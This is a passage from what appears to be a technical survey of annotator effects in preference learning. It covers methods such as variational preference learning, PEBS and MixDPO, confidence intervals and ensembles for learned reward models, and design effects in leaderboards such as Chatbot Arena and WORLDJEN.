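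Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they had no large dataset of realistic preferences from diverse people. They based the users on GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback. One type of user always preferred the more helpful response, and another the more honest one. They left out pairs on which all types agreed. With two types, a reward model based on GPT-2 predicted 74.8% of choices with the method and 49.8% with the pooled loss. With four types, it predicted 61.5% and 53.5%. The method still beat the pooled loss when they flipped a quarter of the survey answers. When they flipped half, which removes all information about the user, it did about as well as the pooled loss.

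When Kim and Kim repeated the test with newer language models, most of the advantage disappeared. The table gives accuracy for a reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their own method, swap-guided preference learning, is in the last column.

| Simulated users | Pooled loss | Variational Preference Learning | Swap-guided version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
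| Four types | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The pooled loss did much better here than in the original two-type test, so the two studies probably used different selections of pairs. With four types, Kim and Kim also found that the encoder gave all users the same distribution at every penalty they tried, and the reward model learned to ignore z. This failure, known as posterior collapse, turns the method back into a pooled model. They suggest that noisy labels make z unreliable early in training, while the prompt and response already let the network predict most labels without it.

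To prevent collapse, they create an imaginary opposite of each user by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in all that user's labels. An extra loss term trains the encoder to give the two users opposite average values of z, which it can't do without using the labels. Together with two changes to the network, this kept z informative in every setting they tested and added less than 1% to the training time of the 8-billion-parameter model.

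*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports a different failure, in which training on two simulated control tasks ended because the original encoder began to output invalid numbers. The study's own methods also predicted unseen users' preferences more accurately. *VISTA* (2026) infers values from survey answers. It adopts the swap idea, then refines each user's z for 100 steps with the rest of the network frozen. It measures the benefit by comparing steering with the user's own z to steering with shuffled ones. This check is useful for any annotator effect, because a model that does no better with the correct person's estimate than with someone else's has not learned anything about individuals.

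### PEBS: correcting scores after training

PEBS avoids the risk of collapse by leaving the reward model alone. Raj takes its finished score $\hat r$ and describes rater j's rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, as

$$s = \alpha_j\,\hat r + \beta_j + \text{noise}.$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ is how many rating points the person adds for each unit of reward, and the offset $\beta_j$ is their general generosity. PEBS fits this line to each person's ratings by least squares and then shrinks the slope:

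$$\hat\alpha_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j\,\hat\alpha_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\alpha_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}.$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{pop}}$ is the population's average slope, τ² is the variance of true slopes across people and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this person's estimate, which is large for someone with few ratings. PEBS treats the offset the same way.

Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM users, who had each given between 6 and 144 ratings. A single line for all users predicted held-out ratings with a typical error of 25.5 points. A separate line for each user cut this to 23.7, and shrinkage cut it further to 23.3, giving the total reduction of 8.58% mentioned at the start. Average log loss on pairwise labels fell by 5.7%, but the median change was close to zero, so a minority of users accounted for most of the improvement.

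Pair accuracy was 0.683 with and without the correction. It has to be the same because, whenever the slope is positive,

$$\alpha_j\hat r(A)+\beta_j > \alpha_j\hat r(B)+\beta_j \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \hat r(A) > \hat r(B).$$

One of the 1,394 users had a slightly negative slope, which did not change the measured accuracy. A correction of this kind can make predicted probabilities more realistic, but it can't change which response the reward model scores higher or which one a best-of-N search selects.

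Most of the reduction in rating error comes from correcting the annotators' offsets. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. Offsets cancel in pairwise comparisons, so the larger gain in ratings is no reason to expect a similar gain in reward-model training.

The gain also depends on how the test divides the data. It was 7.55% when Raj predicted each person's later ratings from their earlier ones, and 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations. So nearly a third of the original gain may reflect similarity within a conversation rather than lasting habits. Predictions got worse for 28.1% of users. PEBS did worse than a single line for everybody with three ratings per person, and did better only once there were five.

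MultiPref's annotators compare responses on a five-point scale. On this dataset, a formula that assumes normally distributed effects predicted an 18% improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.5%. Raj concludes that such data need a different model.

The largest failures were on HelpSteer2. Raj treated its five scoring attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters, and trained reward models on the coherence scores. PEBS then cut the coherence error by 42% with the Phi-3 base model, but raised it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The result for a Mistral model was too uncertain to show whether PEBS helped or hurt. The Llama and Yi reward models gave almost the same score to every response, which leaves very little information for estimating a slope, though Raj doesn't claim that this caused the failures. When Raj trained the reward models on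 verbosity instead, PEBS cut the coherence error by 42% or 43% with all four base models.

These failures involved attributes rather than people. On human ratings from PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error with all three reward models that Raj tried. A developer should still check that a reward model's scores vary enough before fitting a slope to them.

Raj also used the corrected scores to relabel preference pairs and trained new language models on the result. Accuracy for users outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points with a Llama model and 12.9 with a Mistral model. It isn't clear that the annotator effects caused these gains. If both responses in a pair get the same person's correction, the corrected scores rank them in the same order as the uncorrected scores. The gains could come from replacing noisy human labels with the reward model's more consistent judgements.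 Relabelling with uncorrected scores would test this.

### MixDPO: mixed logit without the panel

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, brought mixed logit to direct preference optimisation. The usual version multiplies every score gap by a fixed number β, which sets how strongly a gap affects the choice. MixDPO draws β from a distribution whose shape it learns during training, either log-normal or gamma. Its loss over N labels, up to a constant factor, is

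$$-\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r_k)\big].$$

The average over β is inside the logarithm for each label. MixDPO therefore uses the cross-sectional likelihood, in which every label gets a new draw, and annotator names appear nowhere. A panel version would keep one β for all of an annotator's labels:

$$-\sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r_{it})\Big].$$

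Suppose β is 0.5 for half of the annotators and 2 for the other half, and two comparisons each have a score gap of 1. The average probability that an annotator picks the higher-scoring response is 0.752. In the panel version, the same annotator picks it both times with probability 0.582, which gives a correlation of 0.09 between the two choices. MixDPO multiplies the two average probabilities, which gives 0.565 and makes the correlation zero for any distribution of β it learns.

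*MiCRo* (2025) also works with preference pairs rather than annotators, but it uses groups instead of strengths. It assigns each pair to a hidden group, with probabilities that depend on the prompt. This can capture disagreement between groups, but the model treats two labels from one person as no more likely to come from the same group than labels from two people on the same prompts.

Because β is always positive, averaging over it can't reverse a preference. It replaces the logistic curve with another S-shaped curve that also passes through 50% at a gap of zero. MixDPO is therefore ordinary direct preference optimisation with a different curve, which penalises large errors less. If the model favours the wrong response by a gap of 50, the usual loss with β = 0.1 is 5.0, while the loss with MixDPO's initial gamma distribution is about 3.0. Like the sign estimator, though less drastically,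 MixDPO limits the influence of labels that the model gets badly wrong. This could help with mislabelled data even if all annotators had the same tastes.

The researchers trained two small models on three datasets of human preferences. On 425 randomly chosen examples per dataset, GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the trained model's answer.

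| Dataset and model | Usual loss | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

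With 425 independent examples, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so several of the smaller differences could be chance. The gamma version's gain of 11.2 points on PRISM with Pythia is statistically significant, but so are its declines on Anthropic HH. The paper's appendix has another set of win rates for the same settings, in which that gain is only 5.3 points because the usual loss wins 58.7% instead of 51.1%. In the same set, a log-normal distribution that the researchers did not adjust won 63.5%, compared with 61.0% for the learned version. This suggests that the shape of the curve may explain the improvement more than anything the model learned about differences between people.

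Imai and colleagues also interpret the learned variance of β as a measure of how much preferences differ in a dataset. The variance fell fastest on Anthropic HH (about 115 annotators) and stayed higher on PRISM (over 1,500) and Community Alignment (over 3,000). But the average β was also lower on Anthropic HH, and reducing every β by the same proportion reduces the variance. The loss doesn't distinguish variation in β between people from variation between one person's comparisons.

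Other models do give each annotator a fixed strength. Liu and colleagues describe several in which a personal β measures how reliably someone follows a common reward. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses all of a person's comparisons to estimate how often they give each answer when another is correct, and infers the correct answers at the same time. These methods account for some dependence between one person's labels, but they assume that everybody is trying to report the same preference, so they treat an annotator with unusual tastes as unreliable.

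### The case against annotator effects in training

Adding annotator effects to a reward model may barely improve its accuracy. Suppose the utility difference between two responses varies across people, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A pooled model that always predicts the more popular response is right 61.6% of the time, and even a model given each annotator's exact utility difference would be right only 63.6% of the time. But labels from the same person have a correlation of about 0.05, so with 500 labels per person the design effect is about 27 and the naive standard error is five times too small. A team that drops annotator effects because they add only two points of accuracy could badly underestimate its margin of error.

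Many datasets also have too few labels per person. For one taste with a standard deviation of 0.5, a shrinkage estimate based on five labels puts only 24% of the weight on the person's own data. The weight rises to 70% with 37 labels, about the average in HelpSteer2, and to 93% with 225, as in MultiPref. Estimating sixteen tastes would take considerably more labels per person. Datasets with thousands of labels per person solve this problem but tend to have few people. In the InstructGPT data, fitting a model with 16 tastes would require estimating 136 variances and covariances from about 40 contractors.

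To fit annotator effects, the developer must record who gave which label. Barreto and colleagues point out that an anonymous code for each rater is enough. Even so, a vector that predicts someone's reactions to political or medical questions is sensitive. The privacy risk is smaller for a single shared policy, because the developer can delete the personal weights after training. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts Variational Preference Learning to federated training, which keeps each person's labels on their own device. Demographic groups are a poor substitute for individual records. Of six traits that Raj tested on PRISM, only gender was clearly related to people's offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in those offsets.

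Confounding is harder to fix after the data are collected. Suppose ten programmers label only coding answers and prefer short ones, while ten writers label only essays and prefer long ones. The labels fit equally well whether everyone likes short code and long essays or programmers like brevity in everything. A pooled network would probably attribute the pattern to the prompts. A model with annotator effects might attribute part of it to the annotators and then underestimate a new user's preference for short code. This assignment of work violates panel mixed logit's assumption that people's tastes are unrelated to the comparisons they see.

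An encoder can introduce the same error by encoding the topic of a person's prompts instead of their tastes. The risk is greater in datasets such as PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts. A developer can reduce it by assigning prompts at random or by giving all annotators some of the same comparisons. If the programmers and writers each labelled 50 coding answers and 50 essays from a common set, the developer could see how much of the difference came from the people rather than the prompts.

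## Confidence intervals for a learned reward

A team that leaves annotator effects out of its reward model still needs to know how far to trust the scores. If the model scores one answer 1.4 and another 1.1, the gap of 0.3 might or might not reappear in a second round of data collection.

### Where the error comes from

If the developer repeated the whole project, the learned reward would differ for several reasons. Annotators would sometimes choose differently on close calls, which is label noise. The vendor would send different annotators, with different tastes. The prompts would also change, and preferences can depend on the prompt, since people may want more caution in medical answers than in jokes. Even with identical data, the network would start from different random values and see the labels in a different order.

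Each of these would raise the gap in some repetitions and lower it in others, so an interval can in principle account for all of them. A wrong model, such as one that causes attenuation, shifts the gap in the same direction every time, and an interval around the estimate doesn't correct for that.

Developers mostly estimate the error from the disagreement among a set of reward models, called an ensemble, or with a Bayesian last layer. The latter keeps the network fixed and estimates a distribution for the weights that turn its final features into a score. The table shows what these methods cover, along with two that treat each annotator's labels as a block.

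| Method | Label noise | Annotators | Prompts | Training randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula or Bayesian last layer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ensemble with different random seeds | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ensemble with resampled labels | Yes | No | If prompts rarely repeat | Yes |
| Ensemble with resampled annotators | Yes | Yes | If annotators rarely share prompts | Yes |
| Clustered formula on last-layer features | Yes | Yes | If annotators rarely share prompts | No |

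Label noise and the choice of annotators don't have to be treated separately if each label comes from a newly drawn person. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows this for a single comparison. With m labels from m random annotators, the share who prefer one response has variance p(1 − p)/m, whether people disagree because their stable preferences differ or because they label carelessly. This formula doesn't hold when the same person gives repeated labels.

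### Intervals that allow for annotator reliability

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derived intervals for a reward model in which some annotators are more reliable than others. An annotator with profile x, which lists traits such as age and education, prefers A to B with probability

$$\sigma\big(s(x)\,[r(A)-r(B)]\big).$$

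Raising an annotator's reliability s(x) from 1 to 2 has the same effect as doubling the score gap. At 0 the annotator is guessing, and below 0 they tend to pick the worse answer. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed last-layer features, r(A) = θ·φ(A), and the reliability is a weighted sum of traits with weights γ. These weights are unknown except for one, which is fixed because otherwise doubling every reliability and halving every reward would leave the predictions unchanged.

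The algorithm alternates between improving θ and improving γ. If it starts close enough to the true values, the estimated reward is approximately normal in large samples, with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat r(A)\big)\approx\frac{\phi(A)^\top\,\tilde{\mathcal I}^{-1}\phi(A)}{n},\qquad \tilde{\mathcal I}=\mathcal I_{\theta\theta}-\mathcal I_{\theta\gamma}\,\mathcal I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}\,\mathcal I_{\gamma\theta}.$$

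The matrix $\mathcal I_{\theta\theta}$ is the information per label about the reward when the reliabilities are known. The subtracted term accounts for estimating the reliabilities from the same labels, which widens the interval.

This theory assumes that labels are independent once the context is known. Formally, it requires n independent rows, each with its own profile, prompt, responses and label. Two labels from one person are then no more alike than labels from two people with the same profile. Repeating a profile does little harm in itself, because under the model, labels differ from their predicted probabilities by zero on average for any profile. Problems arise when people have tastes that the profile doesn't explain. A person's reliability stretches or shrinks all their reward gaps together, much like the personal slope in Raj's PEBS, so the model can't represent two people who agree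 about accuracy but disagree about length.

In simulations, the 95% intervals for the reward coefficients contained the true values 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time with 200, 400 and 600 labels, respectively. For four specific rewards, coverage was between 91.7% and 94.3% in the two smaller samples and about 95% in the largest. But the simulations drew a new profile for each label and gave annotators no lasting individual preferences, so they didn't test the intervals on repeated judgements from the same annotator.

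The real data did contain repeated judgements from the same annotator. Liu, Lu and Sun used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM's 1,500 annotators and trained the model on 80% of them, or about 23 per person. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be about 3.2 and the intervals would be too narrow by a factor of 1.8. Each annotator also scored several responses, and the comparisons come from those scores, so they are no more independent than comparisons from an InstructGPT ranking.

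The problem is probably worse for the reliability estimates. The coefficient for annotators aged 45 to 54 is 0.252, with an interval from 0.247 to 0.257. If the group had 200 people whose reliabilities varied with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average would be 0.014, no matter how many labels they gave. That is more than five times the standard error implied by the interval. These estimates also affect the rewards, because groups with higher estimated reliability have more influence on θ. If a group has a low estimated reliability because its tastes are unusual, the model will partly discount those tastes.

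A different approximation can make the intervals too wide. Liu, Lu and Sun compare answers from two language models by adding the variances of the two scores, on the grounds that the answers are independent. But both scores use the same estimated θ, so their errors are correlated, and the variance of the gap between them should be calculated from φ(A) − φ(B). The scores of similar answers share most of their error, which cancels in the gap. In one example, the estimated gap is 0.022 and the interval runs from −1.138 to 1.183. When gaps whose intervals included zero were counted as ties, one model had a win rate of 50.373% over 805 prompts, or only six more wins than losses.

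### The cautious best-of-N rule

Liu, Lu and Sun's cautious version of best-of-N sampling picks the response with the highest lower confidence bound, so it can choose a response with a slightly lower score if that score is more certain. They prove that the expected shortfall from the best available response shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. That guarantee would fail for a fixed group of annotators with lasting tastes.

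The test of the rule used 128 generated answers to each of 805 prompts, and a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the answers that each rule picked.

| Candidates per prompt | Usual rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The cautious rule performed better at every size, by 0.7% to 2.2%. Across this selection rule and three others, adding caution helped in 17 of 20 comparisons. The published results have no margins of error, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

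In the table, both rules lost about 50 points as the search widened from 40 candidates to 128, while caution never gained more than 6. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from errors that the intervals don't measure, such as features that don't capture what makes an answer good.

### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

Training randomness alone can noticeably change the score a reward model gives. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and got widely varying scores for one correct answer about who created Superman. The spread of scores across an ensemble measures this variation, and averaging the scores reduces it.

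The members share their annotators, though. If the 20 people in the sample happen to like bluntness more than the public does, all ten models will learn to reward it, and their agreement will look like confidence. Write the error of member j as $c+u_j$, where c is common to all members and $u_j$ is its own. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that for M members

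$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{M},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Disagreement between ensemble members does not include c, the error they all share. In the running example of 20 annotators with 500 labels each, c has a standard deviation of 0.114. If random seeds add 0.05, the members of a ten-model ensemble will differ by about 0.05, but their average will have a standard error of 0.115. Resampling individual labels for each member would add only the label noise of 0.020 to the disagreement.

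Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal the common error. If the true quality of some answers were higher by an amount h and every ensemble member's error on them were lower by h, the scores would be the same. To tell such cases apart, a developer needs either outside evidence, which for annotator error means labels from other people, or an assumption about how the existing annotators were sampled. In Afrin and Shihab's audit of reward models from several families, an ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models.

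Bayesian last-layer methods have the same gap for a different reason. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, gives the usual formula for the uncertainty of a score, $\sqrt{\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi}$. Here H is the matrix from the earlier cluster-robust formula, $\sum_k w_k\,d_k d_k^\top$ with weights $w_k=p(1-p)$, plus a term for the prior. The sum treats each label separately, regardless of which annotator gave it. Entering every label twice would therefore shrink the uncertainty by a factor of about 1.4 without adding any information. RewardUQ's implementation leaves out $w_k$ to reduce the computation needed for updates. Since $w_k$ is at most 0.25, this at least halves the uncertainty when the data outweigh the prior, although a scaling factor applied afterwards can compensate.

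No method was best in all of RewardUQ's tests, and the starting model mattered more than the method. The confidence bounds looked well calibrated in that they were rarely inconsistent with how often one answer beat another in a benchmark. That doesn't show whether a new group of annotators would have produced scores inside the bounds. The main training set, UltraFeedback, takes its preferences from GPT-4, so there was no sample of people to generalise from.

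Some recent models predict a variance for each response, which is easy to confuse with a margin of error. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the variance to represent disagreement between annotators. Adding annotators would shrink the error of the average but not this disagreement. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) separates ambiguity in the labels from uncertainty about the model's final-layer weights. The estimated uncertainty about the weights will still be too small if the calculation treats each label as independent.

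### Resampling annotators before retraining

One possible remedy for neural reward models is based on the cluster bootstrap described earlier. For each resample of annotators, the developer retrains the reward model from the same pretrained language model, with a new random seed, and records the score gap between the two responses in each pair of interest. The standard deviation of a pair's gap across the runs estimates the standard error of that gap.

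This estimate includes variation from both the annotators and training randomness. To separate them, the developer can retrain a few times on the original data with different seeds and subtract the variance across those runs from the total variance. If the total standard deviation is 0.15 and seeds alone give 0.10, the labels and annotators account for a standard deviation of about 0.11. Averaging the resampled models into an ensemble won't reduce the variation from labels and annotators, since the models all draw on the same 20 people.

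Compute is the main obstacle. Five runs estimate a standard deviation to within about 35%, ten to within 24% and fifty to within 10%, but fifty runs take fifty times as much compute as one. Having only 20 annotators adds an error of roughly 16%, which more runs cannot remove.

A cheaper version trains the network once and works with its last-layer features. Let c be the difference in features between responses A and B, $\hat s_i$ annotator i's total score from the cluster-robust formula, and H the matrix above with its weights included. Then

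$$e_i=c^\top H^{-1}\hat s_i,\qquad \mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{J}{J-1}\sum_{i=1}^{J}e_i^2.$$

The number $e_i$ is roughly how far annotator i shifts the estimated gap. In the running example, someone whose taste is 0.5 above average raises it by 0.025. The developer computes $H^{-1}\hat s_i$ once for each annotator, and then each new pair of responses needs only J dot products.

This shortcut treats the features as fixed, although the network would have learned different features from different annotators. Barreto and colleagues found that refitting only the last layer of a pooled model didn't help it predict new raters, which suggests that its features can miss much of how people differ. If they do, the shortcut would understate the error. With thousands of features and 20 annotators, the estimated standard error will also be too small for some pairs by chance, and a search for high lower bounds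 will tend to find those pairs. Using the larger of the clustered and ordinary standard errors would give some protection.

Both procedures follow from the theory of clustered data, but their coverage for neural reward models appears to be untested. RewardUQ describes ensembles that vary the random seed or resample the dataset, but does not mention resampling by annotator. A simulation with known annotator tastes could test this coverage by counting how often the intervals contain the true gap.

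### A coverage test with other clusters

The closest test so far is of confidence intervals for an average rating rather than a learned reward. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, simulated 10,000 observations in clusters of between about 3 and 100, with some ratings missing. They estimated the average rating 500 times for each cluster size. Only the cluster-robust intervals reached 95% coverage, while those that assumed independence fell short.

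These clusters were abstract groups of observations. Zeng and colleagues consider users as one application, but in their real data, from the OpenAssistant collection of rated conversations, each cluster was a conversation tree. The data contained 9,808 trees and 81,937 messages. In one analysis, allowing for dependence within trees made the intervals at least 10% wider. In another, the interval that assumed independence missed the true value of average humour, while the cluster-robust interval contained it. Clustering by tree doesn't account for dependence between one person's ratings in different trees.

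The result supports cluster-robust intervals in general, but it doesn't extend easily to a small group of annotators who each give many labels. Its theorem requires the square of the largest cluster size, divided by the total number of observations, to approach zero. For 20 annotators with 500 labels each, that ratio is 25. Computing time is also a concern, since the cluster bootstrap took about 20 hours for each type of rating even without a neural network to retrain.

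### Training a policy on an overconfident score

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how much a cautious developer should deduct for uncertainty. If the error is normal with variance V, and λ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original language model, the cautious reward is

$$\tilde r=\hat r-\frac{V}{2\lambda}.$$

Using the same λ for drift and caution is a convenient default, but the two values could differ. The deduction is proportional to the variance, so ignoring a design effect of 32 makes the deduction 1/32 of its correct size.

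In the earlier example, annotators differ a lot over bluntness and little over accuracy. Suppose a blunter answer scores 0.30 above a reference answer, a more accurate one scores 0.20 above it, and λ is 0.1. Both scores have an ordinary standard error of 0.020, which gives a deduction of 0.002. Training then multiplies the odds of the blunt answer, relative to the reference, by about 20, and those of the accurate answer by about 7. With the correct variances, the deduction is 0.252 for the blunt answer and 0.005 for the accurate one, and training multiplies their odds by about 1.6 and 7 respectively.

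Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the risk with three possible responses whose scores have very different variances. A policy that ignored the variances did worse than choosing at random in 39% of simulations, compared with 0.15% for one that used them. Their calculation assumes that the variances are known and errors are independent across responses. Annotator error is harder to deal with because it is correlated across responses. If the sampled annotators like bluntness, blunt answers get higher scores on every prompt, and the policy becomes blunter everywhere.

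### Active labelling that stops too early

Developers can also use uncertainty to decide which labels to collect. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) computes this uncertainty from the last layer and uses it to choose which comparisons people see next. However, Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

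If a developer stops collecting labels once the estimated standard error reaches a target, underestimating the error makes them stop too early. Suppose the target is 0.05 for one taste, and the developer has 20 annotators with the same variation in taste as in the running example. The ordinary formula gives 0.05 after 1,600 labels, or 80 per person, but the true standard error at that point is 0.12. More labels from the same people could never bring it below 0.11, so a better stopping rule would also have to indicate when to recruit more annotators. Reaching the target takes 120 annotators and 9,600 labels at 80 labels each, or 260 annotators and 2,600 labels at 10 labels each.

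## Model rankings and test scores built from repeated judgements

Public leaderboards, which mostly fit the Bradley-Terry model with one score per language model, also use repeated judgements. Some have tens of thousands of voters and others fewer than ten, so the harm from ignoring who voted can range from almost none to serious.

### Chatbot Arena's intervals

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to calculate a confidence interval for each model's score on the public voting site of that name: a bootstrap and a sandwich formula. They chose the sandwich formula because, in a simulation, it gave narrower intervals in large samples.

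The ordinary sandwich formula allows for the possibility that real win rates may not follow the Bradley-Terry curve, but it treats each vote separately, so it isn't cluster-robust. In their main text, Chiang and colleagues don't describe grouping votes by user for either interval. They checked coverage on votes simulated from known scores, and the simulation included no lasting differences between voters.

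The site did keep some record of who voted. Chiang and colleagues compared the votes from each IP address with earlier votes on the same pairs of models to find anomalous users. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) report in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that the site also limited how many votes an address could cast in a day. An analyst could cluster votes by address, although people may share an address or use more than one.

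### Why very active users matter

In early 2024, Chatbot Arena had 243,329 votes, an average of 2.7 per user. If everyone had voted equally often and ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be only 1.17, and the intervals would need to be 8% wider.

But some people voted far more than that. For one test, Chiang and colleagues sampled 25 ordinary users who had each cast at least 50 votes. When user i casts $m_i$ votes, the design effect is

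$$1+(\tilde m-1)\rho,\qquad \tilde m=\frac{\sum_i m_i^2}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

The average $\tilde m$ weights each user by their number of votes. Suppose 1% of users cast 50 votes each and the rest shared the remaining votes equally. The average would still be 2.7 votes per user, but $\tilde m$ would be about 11. The design effect would be 2.0, so the intervals would need to be about 40% wider.

That calculation applies to a quantity that all of a person's votes help to estimate, such as the effect of answer length, which the site's "style-controlled" rankings adjust for. Repeated votes affect a single model's score less, because someone who casts 50 votes among 50 equally common models sees each model only about twice. In the same example, the design effect for a model's score would be about 1.04, or about 1.2 for a new model that appeared in a fifth of all comparisons. Chatbot Arena's published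 intervals are therefore probably a little too narrow for most models, and more so for a model that a few enthusiasts tested heavily in its first weeks.

### The current leaderboard

LMArena, the company that took over Chatbot Arena, has since released the code behind its leaderboards. The code still fits a Bradley-Terry model, but it calculates intervals from a formula instead of a bootstrap, which helped make it more than 30 times faster. The company's example loads only the two models' names and the winner, with no column for the voter, so the program can't group votes by user.

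The site, now called Arena, lists a model once its score has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). The policy sets no minimum number of voters. It lets the site sample new and leading models more often, and the regression reweights the votes to correct for how often each pair of models appeared. This reweighting does not adjust for how often each person voted.

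Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks a model could hold, given every model's confidence interval. If the intervals are too narrow, the rank spreads will be too. Zhao and colleagues counted about 2 million votes by October 2024, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported over 3 million some months later. The design effect depends on how many votes each user cast, which these totals don't show.

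Newer statistical methods can have the same gap. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with flexible machine-learning estimates and derives valid intervals for the resulting rankings. But it assumes that the records are independent draws, and the records don't identify the annotator.

### Seven annotators and 2,696 votes

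Ignoring repeated voters is riskier in a small expert study. *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) ranked six video-generation models. Each model made one video for each of 50 prompts, which gave 750 pairs to compare. Seven annotators cast 2,696 votes. Three judged all 750 pairs, supplying 83% of the votes, and the other four judged between 50 and 150 pairs each.

The researchers resampled individual votes 1,000 times to calculate 95% intervals, which extend about 20 points either side of each score on a scale where the average model scores 1,500. They concluded that the models form three clear tiers, with the top two models 54 points ahead of the next and the last model 107 points behind the one above it.

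We can estimate how much repeated judgements could widen these intervals from the number of votes each annotator cast, which gives $\tilde m = 647$. About a third of those votes, 216, involve any given model. Two of an annotator's votes on a model have correlation ρ if the opponent was the same both times. If the opponents differed, the correlation is about half as large, assuming that an annotator's taste for one model is unrelated to their taste for another. With five possible opponents, the average correlation is 0.6ρ, so the design effect for a model's score is roughly 1 + 129ρ.

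The table shows the resulting intervals for some assumed values of ρ. They are illustrations, not measurements.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Interval for one score | Interval for a gap between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ±20 | ±31 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | ±30 | ±47 |
| 0.05 | 7.5 | ±55 | ±85 |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | ±75 | ±116 |

At ρ = 0.01, both gaps between tiers would still be distinguishable from zero. At 0.05 only the larger gap would be, and at 0.1 neither would. The larger multiplier appropriate for seven annotators would widen the intervals by at least another quarter. The ranking could still be right, but if ρ is near 0.1, the study can't show that a different seven people would produce the same tiers.

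Some of the study's results suggest that annotators had lasting differences. Two annotators agreed on 66.9% of pairs on average, while one annotator who did the whole task twice gave the same answer on 89.7%. But that annotator was a co-author and may not be typical. The repeat also used the same videos, so it shows that the annotator's judgements of those videos were stable, but not whether the annotator consistently favoured a particular model across prompts. ρ depends on that consistency across prompts.

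Inbasekar and colleagues released the votes with an anonymous code for each annotator, so anyone could estimate ρ or refit the ranking leaving out one annotator at a time. A full analysis would also account for shared prompts. When the researchers ranked the same videos with an AI judge, they resampled prompts instead of votes and got intervals of roughly ±65 points. These are wider partly because the judge gave one result per pair of videos, while people gave an average of 3.6 votes per pair.

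### Demographic terms

Some rankings do include information about the voter. HUMAINE, a project by the survey company Prolific, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 language models in conversation. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, give each model a basic score θ and adjust it for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Apart from an allowance for ties, the choice between models A and B depends on

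$$\eta=\theta_A-\theta_B+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\big(u_A-u_B\big),\qquad u_A=u_A^{\text{age}}+u_A^{\text{ethnicity}}+u_A^{\text{politics}}.$$

The data determine how large the adjustments should be, and shrinkage keeps them small where there is little evidence. The researchers then weight the groups to match census data.

These terms can change what the ranking estimates. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55, so a leaderboard with mostly young voters would rank it higher than the general public would. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

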